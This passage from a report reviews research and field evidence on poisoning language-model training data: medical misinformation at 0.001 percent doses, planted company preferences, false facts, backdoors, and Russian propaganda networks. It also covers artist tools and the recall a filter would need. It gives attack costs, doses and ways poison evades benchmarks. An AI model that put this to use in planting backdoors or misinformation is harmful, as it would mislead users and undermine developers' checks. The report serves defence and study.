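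The team then reduced the amount of misinformation. In its smallest attack, misinformation about vaccines replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, and harmful content rose by 4.8 percent, according to a passage from the study quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. TechSpot reports that, at the same poisoning rate, more than 7 percent of answers contained incorrect information. That figure is a weaker measure of the attack's effect because models also make medical errors without poisoned data.

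On five standard medical benchmarks, the poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones, so a developer who relied on those tests would have released the poisoned models. The benchmarks may not have detected the poisoning because such tests are mostly multiple choice, whereas Alber and colleagues had clinicians judge passages that the models wrote freely. Instruction tuning and changes to the prompt did not solve the problem, and the team then built a separate tool for checking medical answers.

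Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and two trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They kept the poison rate at 0.001 percent, assuming that success depends on the rate. If the number of poisoned articles matters more, far fewer might be enough. The estimated cost covers only the writing. Getting 40,000 articles into a corpus would take about 800,000 crawled pages if one in twenty survived, the rate estimated earlier for original pages in one open pipeline.

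Some accounts overstate the result. The poisoned models gave modestly more harmful answers and otherwise performed normally, but according to Tangermann's headline, 0.001 percent was enough to compromise the "whole thing." NYU Langone, the hospital where members of the team work, wrote that they had injected misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2, although the team trained its own models and Llama 2 appears only in the cost estimate.

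### Preferences between rival companies

Graf and colleagues tested whether text in the style of reader comments could make a model favour one company over a competitor. The pairs were Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that praised the chosen company for qualities such as safety or cost. They repeated 40 of these many times in the training data and kept the other 20 for testing. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter. Each model then received instruction tuning on clean chat and safety examples.

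The team did not measure the preference by asking the models for an opinion. It took each test question and two ready-made answers, identical except that the company names had changed places, and calculated how probable the model found each one. The model counted as favouring company A if

ln P(answer that prefers A to B | question) > ln P(same answer with the names swapped | question)

The score is the share of test questions on which a model gives a higher probability to the answer favoring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the company names swapped. For example, if the question is which of two kettle makers is more reliable, a model might give the answer praising the first maker a probability of one in a million and the swapped answer one in two million. It would hardly ever write either answer word for word, but the comparison shows which maker it favors. Clean models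 scored between 51 and 57 percent.

This measure can detect a preference too slight to notice in conversation. But it counts a slight preference the same as an overwhelming one, so a score of 70 percent doesn't mean that 70 percent of users would see the model praise the company. The table shows how many percentage points higher each poisoned model scored than a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
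|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

At the highest poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of its shift after instruction tuning, and the largest kept about 14 percent. In the largest model, the poisoning rate no longer seemed to matter. A rate of 0.01 percent left a shift of 3.3 points, slightly more than a rate of 0.1 percent did. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, differences this small may be due to chance.

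In these runs the poison was written as a dialogue with labelled speakers, which a filter could easily find. Plain text without labels, which looks more like a real comment, worked almost as well before tuning. After tuning, the plain text caused no measurable shift in the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

Graf and colleagues report the dose as a rate, but their results before tuning track the amount of poison more closely. The 65-million-parameter model saw about 260,000 poisoned tokens at a rate of 0.01 percent and shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model saw about 284,000 at a rate of 0.001 percent and shifted by 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison, the smaller model shifted by 18.6 points and the larger by 17.6. Extra clean text may therefore give little protection against a planted preference, as with the gibberish backdoor. But the model trained on more text was also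 larger, and larger models may have learned more from each example.

An outsider would struggle to place even the 284,000 tokens. They amount to about 5,700 average-length comments, and at the inclusion rates estimated earlier, an attacker would have to post more than 140,000 comments to get that many into the corpus. The team also repeated the same 40 passages throughout the training data, up to about 26,000 times each for the largest model. A developer who removes repeated text might delete many of the copies.

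### Why preferences faded while backdoors grew stronger

Larger models kept less of a planted preference, whereas Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor grew stronger as models got larger. One explanation is that clean data often counteracts a preference but seldom a trigger. Post-training examples include requests for advice or comparisons, and a model that learns to answer them even-handedly may lose a bias towards one company. If larger models learn this faster, they would also lose more of the bias.

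An experiment with false capital cities partly supports this. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) taught a small open model false capitals for certain countries, then trained it further on text that left those countries out. False answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts. Training on the correct capitals suppressed the false answers, so clean text helped only when it contradicted the false fact. The same would explain why instruction tuning did not help Alber and colleagues' medical models, if the tuning examples contained little about the poisoned topics.

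The result does not fully explain Graf and colleagues' finding, because their tuning examples probably contained little about Airbus or Renault. The examples may have taught a general habit of balanced comparison, but the team did not test for that.

Some of the contrast comes from differences in how the two teams tested their models. Before tuning, Graf and colleagues asked each model questions in the same format as the poison it had learned from. After tuning, they used the model's own chat format. Part of the drop from 19 points to 2.6 could therefore have occurred because the models did not carry the preference over to a new format. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the chat format had the opposite effect because it hindered the untuned models. However, the change of format does not explain why Graf and colleagues' larger models lost more than the smaller ones.

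Hu and colleagues also used a more lenient measure of success and more stages of post-training. They gave every model the same amount of poison, whereas Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on 20 times as much as their smallest at the same poisoning rate. This difference makes the fading more striking, because the models trained on the most poison kept the smallest share of its effect.

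Planted preferences and false facts outlasted post-training in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, whose method Graf and colleagues adapted, so fading is not inevitable. Zhang and colleagues tested 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, with ten questions for each, so their average depends much less on a few companies. The different tuning data used by the two teams might explain the disagreement. Until someone tries both recipes on the same poisoned model, the near-disappearance of planted preferences at 1.3 billion parameters is weak evidence that commercial models are safe from them.

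Planted claims are also more likely than gibberish to survive an earlier stage, in which some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed the poison meant to make a model produce gibberish or repeat its instructions, but about two thirds of the planted claims remained, since a good paraphrase keeps a sentence's meaning even when the sentence is false.

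### From a false fact to a wrong decision

Tian and Rizoiu's main experiment trained eight open models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 false statements about each chosen capital. The models then rated the false capital as more probable than the true one in 95.8 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. The largest model had the lowest rate, so size gave almost no protection.

The team then used the same models in a guessing game. Eight cards each name a different city, and one of the cities is the capital of a given country. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital is among certain cities, and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits the answers. The rule still picks the right card if one answer is wrong.

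The poison had much less effect here. The false capital won 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained for equally long on true statements. In one family of models, the increase was 14.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 3.1 at 3 billion. The correcting rule hides some damage, but the increase remained when the team removed the correction by asking fewer questions. Other errors increased too. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 found the right capital in 88.1 percent of games after training on true statements and 61.7 percent after training on false ones.

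Asking a model directly can also fail to reveal damage. At half the dose, the two smallest models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but the poison had narrowed its lead over the false one. Those cases produced 26 of the 63 games in which poisoning switched one model from a correct choice to the false capital, and 12 of 18 such games for the other model.

Correcting a poisoned model's facts did not always repair its decisions. In one version of the experiment, the team replaced the true statements with false ones, then trained the poisoned model on the truth. The model again favoured the right capital in at least 96.4 percent of comparisons, but it won only 10.8 percent of games, slightly worse than chance. An unpoisoned model with the same extra training won 88.4 percent. In another version, the team kept the true statements and added false ones, and the corrected model won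 82.7 percent. This second version is closer to an outsider's attack, because someone who posts false pages does not delete the accurate ones.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. In January 2020, police in New South Wales reported that they had taken legal action against 183 people over that season's bushfires, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 passages based on such posts, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The model described arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers included the number 183.

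The team varied the number and the wording separately to find out which had taught the model the false claim. Passages that gave the correct figure of 24 but called the cases arrests for arson still led to the false claim in 58 percent of answers. Passages with the wrong figure and the correct legal wording never did. An auditor who searched the answers for the wrong figure, 183, would therefore miss much of the misinformation.

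These experiments used very heavy exposure. In the capital-city training for the two smallest models, false statements made up 21 to 35 percent of the tokens, and the bushfire passages made up 1.76 percent. *Layer of Truth* (2025) tracked 52 factual questions through the continued training of a 3-billion-parameter model, with poison rates of 10 to 100 percent. Such studies can show how a planted fact affects a model that has learned it, but they offer little guidance on whether an outsider could plant one in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

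### Insecure code

Attackers can poison code-suggestion models, which propose the next lines while a programmer types, in a similar way. In 2020, Roei Schuster and colleagues showed that adding a few crafted files to a training corpus of public code could lead such a model to suggest weak encryption settings. The model made the bad suggestion when a programmer reached the relevant point in an ordinary program, so the attacker did not have to insert a trigger into the programmer's code. Zhang and colleagues list the study among early attacks on models that were small by current standards.

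The closest result since 2025 comes from Hu and colleagues' backdoor experiments on agents, where the natural cue worked even in forms that the poisoned documents had not contained. This shows that a model can apply what it learned from poisoned documents to technical work it has not seen before. A habit of writing insecure code may also be harder to train away than a bias towards a brand, because insecure code usually runs and later training that rewards working programs may not discourage it.

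### Subjects with little accurate text

A false claim should be easier to plant when few pages discuss its subject. If a corpus contains 100,000 accurate statements about the subject, 1,000 false ones make up about 1 percent of the total. If it contains only 500 accurate statements, the same 1,000 false ones make up two thirds.

An attack's share of the whole corpus can understate its share of the text on its topic. In Alber and colleagues' smallest attack, the false articles held one million tokens, or 0.001 percent of the corpus. If the 4.5 percent of documents that mentioned the team's 60 topics also held 4.5 percent of the tokens, the average topic had about 75 million tokens, and the false articles would equal about 1.3 percent of that. The share would be larger if many of the documents mentioned the topic only in passing. Vaccines, the topic of this attack, are probably more popular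 than most, which would lower the share.

Tian and Rizoiu's results are consistent with this reasoning. Their training data kept 465 true statements about each capital. The two smallest models favoured the true capital in nearly half of the cases when there were 500 false statements, and in none when there were 1,000. But only the number of false statements varied, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their number from that of their share. Pretraining had also included text about these capitals, probably many times, but the models still came to favour false ones. A large amount of accurate text may protect a fact poorly if the poison is concentrated in later training.

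Peng, Wu and Chen made a more direct comparison in *Swallowing the Poison Pills* (2025), and found that altering facts in later training caused more errors on obscure subjects than on prominent ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that does not cover deliberate poisoning, similarly concludes that failures on rarely covered knowledge are systematic and that the distribution of the training data is one of the causes. A model that has barely learned the truth about a subject has less knowledge to counter a false claim.

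The poison's share of the text on a subject is unlikely to explain the whole effect. At a fixed poisoning rate of 0.001 percent, ordinary text about Boeing or Pfizer should have grown in proportion to the poison as Graf and colleagues enlarged their corpus. Yet the shift before tuning grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, so the absolute amount of poison, the size of the model or both must have mattered as well. All three pairs of companies are well known, so the experiment does not show how much further a model would have shifted on two firms that hardly anyone writes about.

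Obscurity probably helps an attacker after pretraining too, because post-training examples are less likely to cover an obscure subject and correct a false claim about it. Obscurity also limits the harm, since few people will ask about the subject. The danger is greatest when a subject is obscure while developers collect their data but becomes important later, as a little-known medicine or a candidate for local office might.

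## Field evidence of attempts by propagandists and protesters

Experiments on planted claims show what poison can do when researchers control the training data. Outside the laboratory, Russian propagandists, artists and opponents of AI have all published material that they may have wanted models to learn from. Anyone who says that such a campaign has poisoned a model is making four claims at once:

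- Intent: somebody published the material in order to influence a model.
- Capture: a crawler collected it.
- Training: a developer trained a model on it.
- Effect: the model's answers changed because of that training.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because a crawler can archive a page that every developer then filters out, and a model can learn a falsehood from someone who wrote only for human readers.

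### A network with hardly any readers

The best-known suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a set of websites that machine-translate pro-Russian articles and repost them for audiences from Niger to Japan. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites publish no original material and copy from Russian state media, officials and Telegram channels.

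The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles a year. The project, a US nonprofit, identified 97 sites, counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites posted over 48 hours in early 2025, and scaled up the average of 213 per site. The estimate is rough because more than half of the articles in the sample came from one Serbian-language site. It is probably too low, because the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which posted 3,474 articles in two days. However, the total may count the same article dozens of times, since a single article may appear on dozens of the sites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reported the projection as the number of articles published in 2024. The network later posted up to 23,000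 articles a day, according to Pulse Z, a European news site.

The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for mass-publishing content in the hope that language models will repeat it. It suspects the Pravda network of this mainly because the sites serve human readers badly. They have no search function, the scrolling is unreliable, and pictures overlap the text. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The operators nevertheless optimized their pages for search engines. The project concluded that the most likely audience was search crawlers and the programs that collect training data.

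This inference is reasonable but indirect. The pages may be clumsy simply because they were made cheaply. The project itself suggests that the network may also want to saturate the web so that other sites quote it, or to make claims seem true by having people see them repeatedly in different places. Either motive could operate alongside grooming. One of the project's arguments is also weak because it relies on the network having appeared in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT. NewsGuard dates the launch to April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT.

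At least one propagandist has openly stated the aim of influencing AI models. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who works in Moscow, told a roundtable there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives "affects future AI" and complained that existing models had learned from Western media. NewsGuard does not report that Dougan runs the Pravda network, so his remark shows only that the idea was circulating among people who make Russian propaganda.

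### The 33 percent figure

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 34 percent of 450 answers, debunked them in 48 percent and did neither in 18 percent. It had tested each chatbot on 15 claims, with three prompts for each claim. NewsGuard asked about the claim neutrally in the first prompt, asked for details as if it were true in the second, and tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation in the third, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, although the app had never been available in Ukraine.

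NewsGuard's figure is a poor guide to what ordinary users see, because two thirds of the prompts pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a general caution. It did not publish separate results for the neutral prompts, which would have been the most informative.

The audit also provides almost no evidence about training. In 56 answers, the chatbot linked to Pravda articles, so it had probably just fetched them. Some of the claims were only weeks old, too recent for a model to have learned them in training. Where there was no link, a chatbot could have found the claim in the outlets that Pravda copies, or accepted the question's premise. In its opening sentence, NewsGuard describes the target as the chatbots' "retrieved data", but it later explains the danger as a flood of disinformation in training data. People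 use the term "LLM grooming" for both, which makes them easy to confuse.

### Data voids

A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so searches mostly turn up unreliable pages. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argued that data voids explain chatbots' use of Pravda better than grooming does.

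On 22 April 2025, the team gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts, running each one four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked, and five concerned details so specific that only Pravda stories covered them. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of the 34 citations, the very specific prompts produced 20, and the well-known claims produced none. The team reasoned that successful grooming should have made Pravda appear in answers to all kinds of questions.

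The team acknowledges that the study is small, and nearly all the citations came from Copilot. The two explanations are also more compatible than the title suggests. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids whether it aims for them or not, and a propagandist who invents a story creates a subject that no reliable source has covered. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin content indiscriminately, whereas a campaign to exploit voids would focus on obscure subjects. Their results weaken the claim that Pravda has changed how chatbots answer in general. But like NewsGuard's, these results mostly reflect what chatbots found while searching, so they can't show whether any model trained on Pravda's articles.

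In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested LLMs with questions about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral Large answered that it had. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and said it had found no independent confirmation. When GDI asked Mistral Large the same question eight times, its answers ranged from repeating the claim as fact to saying there was no evidence for it.

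| Audit | Questions | Answers | Repeated or supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, ten chatbots | 15 false claims, mostly with loaded prompts | 450 | 34%, including some with a caution |
| Alyukov and colleagues, four chatbots | 13 prompts, some on well-known claims | 416 | 5%, counting only answers that confirmed it |
| GDI, Claude Sonnet 5 | Known data voids | 128 | 70%, or about 20% as fact |
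| GDI, Mistral Large | Known data voids | 128 | 71%, or about 34% as fact |

Much of the spread between 5 and 71 percent comes from differences in the questions and scoring rules. Comparing figures from different years would be meaningless unless the auditors kept both the same. None of these figures measures how often the public encounters Russian falsehoods.

GDI also ran a test that blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches. These sites turned up for 30 of 34 matched answers without the block and for one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34). Other sites may have carried the same claims, or the wording of the questions may have led the model to agree. Training is unlikely to explain agreement with a claim like the one about Volnoye, which Russian media reported in July 2026, weeks before the test.

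### Russian sources in election answers

The largest audit suggests that the language of a question matters more than the Pravda network does. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers collected from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6 percent of answers in Russian, 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. The researchers work with the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, a research body that NATO accredits but does not command.

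The team attributes the gap mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages. A coordinated campaign might have raised the share as the election approached, but the share did not rise. Russian-language answers about Sweden's 2026 election showed a similar pattern, with 20.9 percent citing such sources. The Pravda network supplied only 1 percent of the hostile citations, and most of the others led to openly Russian state media and institutions.

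A simple explanation for this result is that a search in Russian finds Russian pages, and the Russian state controls or restricts many of their publishers. Data voids don't explain it as well, because the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. Citing such a page also doesn't mean repeating a lie, and the assistants' answers were generally factual, although they rarely told readers that a source had links to a state.

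The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found something similar when it asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state, and questions biased towards Russia produced more of these citations. In *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the American Sunlight Project combined this share with news surveys, search trends and the average length of a chat to estimate that people in the European Union receive at least 500,000 "Russian-influenced" answers a month. The estimate counts every answer that cites a Russian source as influenced by Russia and assumes that real users ask questions like ISD's. Even if it is right, it measures exposure through retrieval and doesn't show whether any models were poisoned.

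### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

Auditors can check directly whether Common Crawl has captured a site's pages, because anyone can search its archive. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) did so in April 2026. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* reports that the archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab suspects that the crawler had begun to treat the site as more important. Links from other sites may have contributed. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) had already found the network's sites among Wikipedia's sources and in X's Community Notes, which users write to add context to posts.

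Forty thousand pages is a small number compared with the two billion in a single monthly crawl. If the pages passed curation at the rates estimated earlier for Olmo 3, between one in eighty and one in twenty, then 500 to 2,000 of them would reach the final mix. The lower figure is more realistic because the network's articles are copies, and deduplication would remove many of them. At an average of 840 tokens each, the remaining pages would contain between 420,000 and 1.7 million tokens, or at most 0.00003 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining mix.

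That is far below 0.001 percent, the lowest rate in the brand-preference experiments. The absolute amount is less reassuring, because 284,000 poisoned tokens were enough to shift one model's preferences before instruction tuning. But those tokens repeated the same few passages about three companies, while Pravda's articles cover thousands of stories. The articles seem most likely to influence models on obscure claims that the network repeats often and hardly anyone else discusses.

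DFRLab is more confident and writes that the material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects of interest to Russia. It supports its warning with the 250-document experiments, but those tested a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which is a poor guide to how many articles it takes to change a model's answers about Ukraine.

To look for evidence of training, DFRLab gave a model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it could continue with the rest. This works best on a base model, which has had no post-training, because post-training obscures what the model has memorized. DFRLab used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Its training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so DFRLab couldn't use the test to judge Pravda. Tests on older propaganda gave mixed results.

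| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| RT article on supposed US biolabs in Ukraine, January 2023 | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| RRN, a site from the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| Most pages of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms | Empty pages, because the text loads separately | No |
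| Chinese state television press release on a Glassbridge site | Readable text | Almost word for word |
| English-language Pravda site | Roughly 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Mostly too recent to test |

A model that can recite a long passage has almost certainly trained on it, but the copy may not have come from the page in Common Crawl, because news articles and press releases often appear on many sites. Failure to recite a passage is much weaker evidence that the model didn't train on it. Models tend to memorize text they have seen many times, so Llama could have trained on RRN's articles and absorbed some of their claims without being able to recite them. Archived pages don't always end up in a model's training data, and DFRLab takes Llama's failure as a sign of this, but the test can't show that RRN's articles were left out.

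A model that can complete RT's story about biolabs might still call the story false when a user asks, and DFRLab did not measure whether the article had changed any answers. There is also no evidence that RT wrote it with language models in mind. The Pravda network's content was certainly captured, and the network plausibly intended to influence language models, but it is not known whether any models were trained on the content or whether it changed their answers.

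### Leaked plans for imitation encyclopedias

The clearest evidence of intent comes from 73 leaked files of the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, UK and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation. The news outlet Delfi Estonia obtained the files and shared them with other media, according to *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*. Baker and Bengani (2026) described the parts about AI in a Bloomberg News article, *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*.

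The files contain plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks. According to a planning document for Germany dated 15 January 2026, the project had created 200,000 web pages. The document set monthly targets of editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. A proposal for Armenia described a copy of Wikipedia into which editors would insert Russia-friendly material, starting with the most-read pages.

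Most of the documents carry no company logo, but European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the files were genuine. Baker and Bengani also used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in screenshots of the operation's software had existed. Almost all of these sites shared one Russian internet address that also appears in the files, and evidence of this kind would be difficult to fake.

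An outside agency can't literally "train" six companies' models every month, since developers decide when to train and on what. The word may instead mean publishing pages that chatbots will find when they search, which would fit the plan's emphasis on search engines. The Armenian proposal also promised 5,000 visitors a day within three months, so the people behind it still cared about human readers. Contractors have a reason to exaggerate, too. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often overstate their influence to justify their budgets.

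Little is known about what the plans achieved. The German document does not name its websites, so outsiders cannot look for them in a crawl. Bloomberg found three sites with Russian-language copies of Wikipedia pages on Armenia. On one of them, references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union had been removed. The owners registered the sites in January 2026, and the hosting company suspended them on 9 June. A monthly crawl could have captured them in between, but Baker and Bengani report no evidence that one did or that any model was trained on them. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubted that such copies could last without many editors to keep them up to date. Abandoned copies would appeal less to human readers, but a crawl can still capture them while they are online.

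Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Bloomberg that chatbots in smaller languages worried her more than those in English, because developers may have too few speakers on staff to recognize manipulative sources. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They were concerned about both deliberately planted text and ordinary Russian web pages, which are also one-sided because Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as the war and LGBT rights.

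### State media in open corpora

Training data contain far more openly published state media than pages from Pravda. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched the open FineWeb corpora for outlets that governments own, fund or control, and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. About 58 million remain once repeats from later crawls are removed.

The English corpus held 8.26 million pages from Russian state media that had already passed FineWeb's filters. That is about 200 times the number of English-language Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl, and the ratio would still be around 100 if half the state media pages were duplicates.

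State media made up only 0.19 percent of the English pages in the 2025 crawls. Outlets under state editorial control supplied 39 percent of the state media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. These figures use 2025 labels for every year, and the list used for labeling had reclassified the US government's broadcasters as controlled that year. With labels from 2022, the share rose from 33 to 82 percent. The last part of the increase occurred mostly because independent publishers began to block crawlers, rather than because of a large increase in new propaganda. When a broadcaster like the BBC blocks AI companies from using its articles, state-controlled outlets therefore make up a larger share of the news in a corpus.

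State media can be a major source in smaller languages. They supplied 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages, 8.3 percent of the Turkmen and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian. The shares were 1.0 percent for Russian and 0.2 percent for Chinese, which both have far more text from other sources.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested whether state-coordinated text affects models' answers. They found that multilingual training corpora contained text coordinated by the Chinese state, and models that they trained further on this text became more favourable towards the Chinese government. In audits of commercial models, questions in Chinese also drew more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions than the same questions in English. Models favoured governments more in the languages of countries with less media freedom, a result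 that Waight and colleagues describe as correlational.

The further training is good evidence that such text can change a model's answers. The audits of commercial models fit that explanation but can't prove it, because censorship also shapes what ordinary people write in Chinese, and developers may post-train their models differently in each language. Still, this is the strongest case that government-controlled text has changed the answers of models in public use. It required no plan to poison them, since state newspapers have long had human audiences to persuade. Waight and colleagues warn that governments now have an extra reason to control the media.

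### Artists who alter their own images

Protesters usually announce their intentions. Nightshade, a free tool that Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, lets artists poison copies of their own pictures before posting them. It makes changes that a viewer hardly notices but that teach an image generator the wrong association. Enough altered pictures of dogs, for instance, can teach a model to draw cats when a user asks for a dog. The team wanted to make it costly for developers to train on the work of artists who refuse permission.

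In the team's experiments, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, and the damage spread to related concepts. So few were enough because even a dataset of billions of images may contain relatively few for any one concept. People downloaded the tool about 250,000 times in its first five days, but downloads don't show that anyone posted an altered image or that a developer trained on one.

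In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge, the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Texas at San Antonio introduced LightShed, a countermeasure to Nightshade. Because Nightshade is public, they could alter images with it and train a system to recognize the changes. The system detected Nightshade's images with 99.98 percent accuracy in their tests and could largely remove the alterations. A developer could therefore clean a collection before training, although cleaning billions of images would take computing power and a future version of Nightshade might leave different traces. No published measurement shows Nightshade damaging a commercial image generator.

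### Poison Fountain and crawler traps

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, invites website owners to help feed faulty text to AI companies' crawlers. Its anonymous organizers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say they want to damage it. They aim to degrade models in general, which is probably harder than what the Pravda network is trying to do.

Some of the text passed the filters in the rebuilt pipelines described earlier, but that test does not show how much of it real crawlers have collected. The organizers would also need a lot of text, since general damage seems to depend on the poison's share of the corpus. To make up even 0.001 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, about 59 million tokens, or roughly 70,000 documents of average length, would have to survive filtering. No published test has found an effect on a production model.

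Crawler traps such as Nepenthes mainly aim to waste the time of crawlers that ignore a site's rules. They do this by generating endless linked pages, and any harm to a model is a bonus. Some traps contain no poison. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, said it would fill its trap, AI Labyrinth, with accurate but irrelevant text to avoid spreading misinformation.

Researchers found only one Nepenthes page in FineWeb. It shows that such text can get into a training dataset, but one page among billions would have little effect.

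### What outsiders can establish

Outsiders can often show from leaks or public statements that someone intended to influence AI training, and they can check whether Common Crawl captured the pages. A website's server logs may also show that a company's crawler visited, but not what the company did with the pages. Outsiders can see whether a model was trained on the pages only where developers release their corpora or base models. The training data summaries that European law requires are too vague to show this.

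Showing an effect is harder still, because it requires a comparison with the same model trained without the suspect text. Comparing models trained before and after a campaign began doesn't isolate the campaign's effect, since successive models differ in many other ways. Waight and colleagues made a proper comparison by training an open model on the captured material. Their result shows what the material can do to that model at that dose, but a commercial model may have received a far lower dose.

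If a model with web access off stated a falsehood that only one campaign had published, and earlier models did not, that campaign would be the likely source. The Pravda network offers few such falsehoods because it copies its content from other outlets, so a model that learned a claim from its pages would look the same as one that learned it from RT. A developer could test the network's influence much better by searching its own corpus for the network's articles and training a small model with and without them.

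All of these methods are suited to detecting propaganda, which must appear in ordinary answers to be useful. An audit that uses ordinary questions would probably miss a backdoor, so the lack of a confirmed backdoor from public web data is weak evidence that nobody has tried to plant one. The search for replaced images on expired domains could likewise have missed a small attack.

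## What theory says about detecting poisoned data

A developer who can't tell whether anyone has planted a backdoor might try to filter out poisoned documents before training. Whether this can work depends on how many poisoned documents the filter can safely miss, and on whether anything in them distinguishes them from clean ones.

### How good a filter would have to be

Suppose *n* poisoned documents enter a corpus, and the attack fails if *k* or fewer of them remain. A filter's recall, the share of poisoned documents it catches, must then satisfy:

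recall ≥ 1 − *k*/*n*

The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, so 100 is a cautious value for *k*.

| Poisoned documents that enter | Recall needed if 100 are harmless |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 2,500 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% |

If a filter catches 99 percent of poisoned documents, the attacker would therefore have to get more than 10,000 of them to the filter, instead of just over 100. That is a hundred times as much work, but a determined spammer might still manage it.

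Recall is also an average. If a filter had an independent 60 percent chance of catching each of 250 documents, it would miss more than 100 of them nearly half the time. Real misses probably cluster, because documents written from the same template tend to be caught or missed together.

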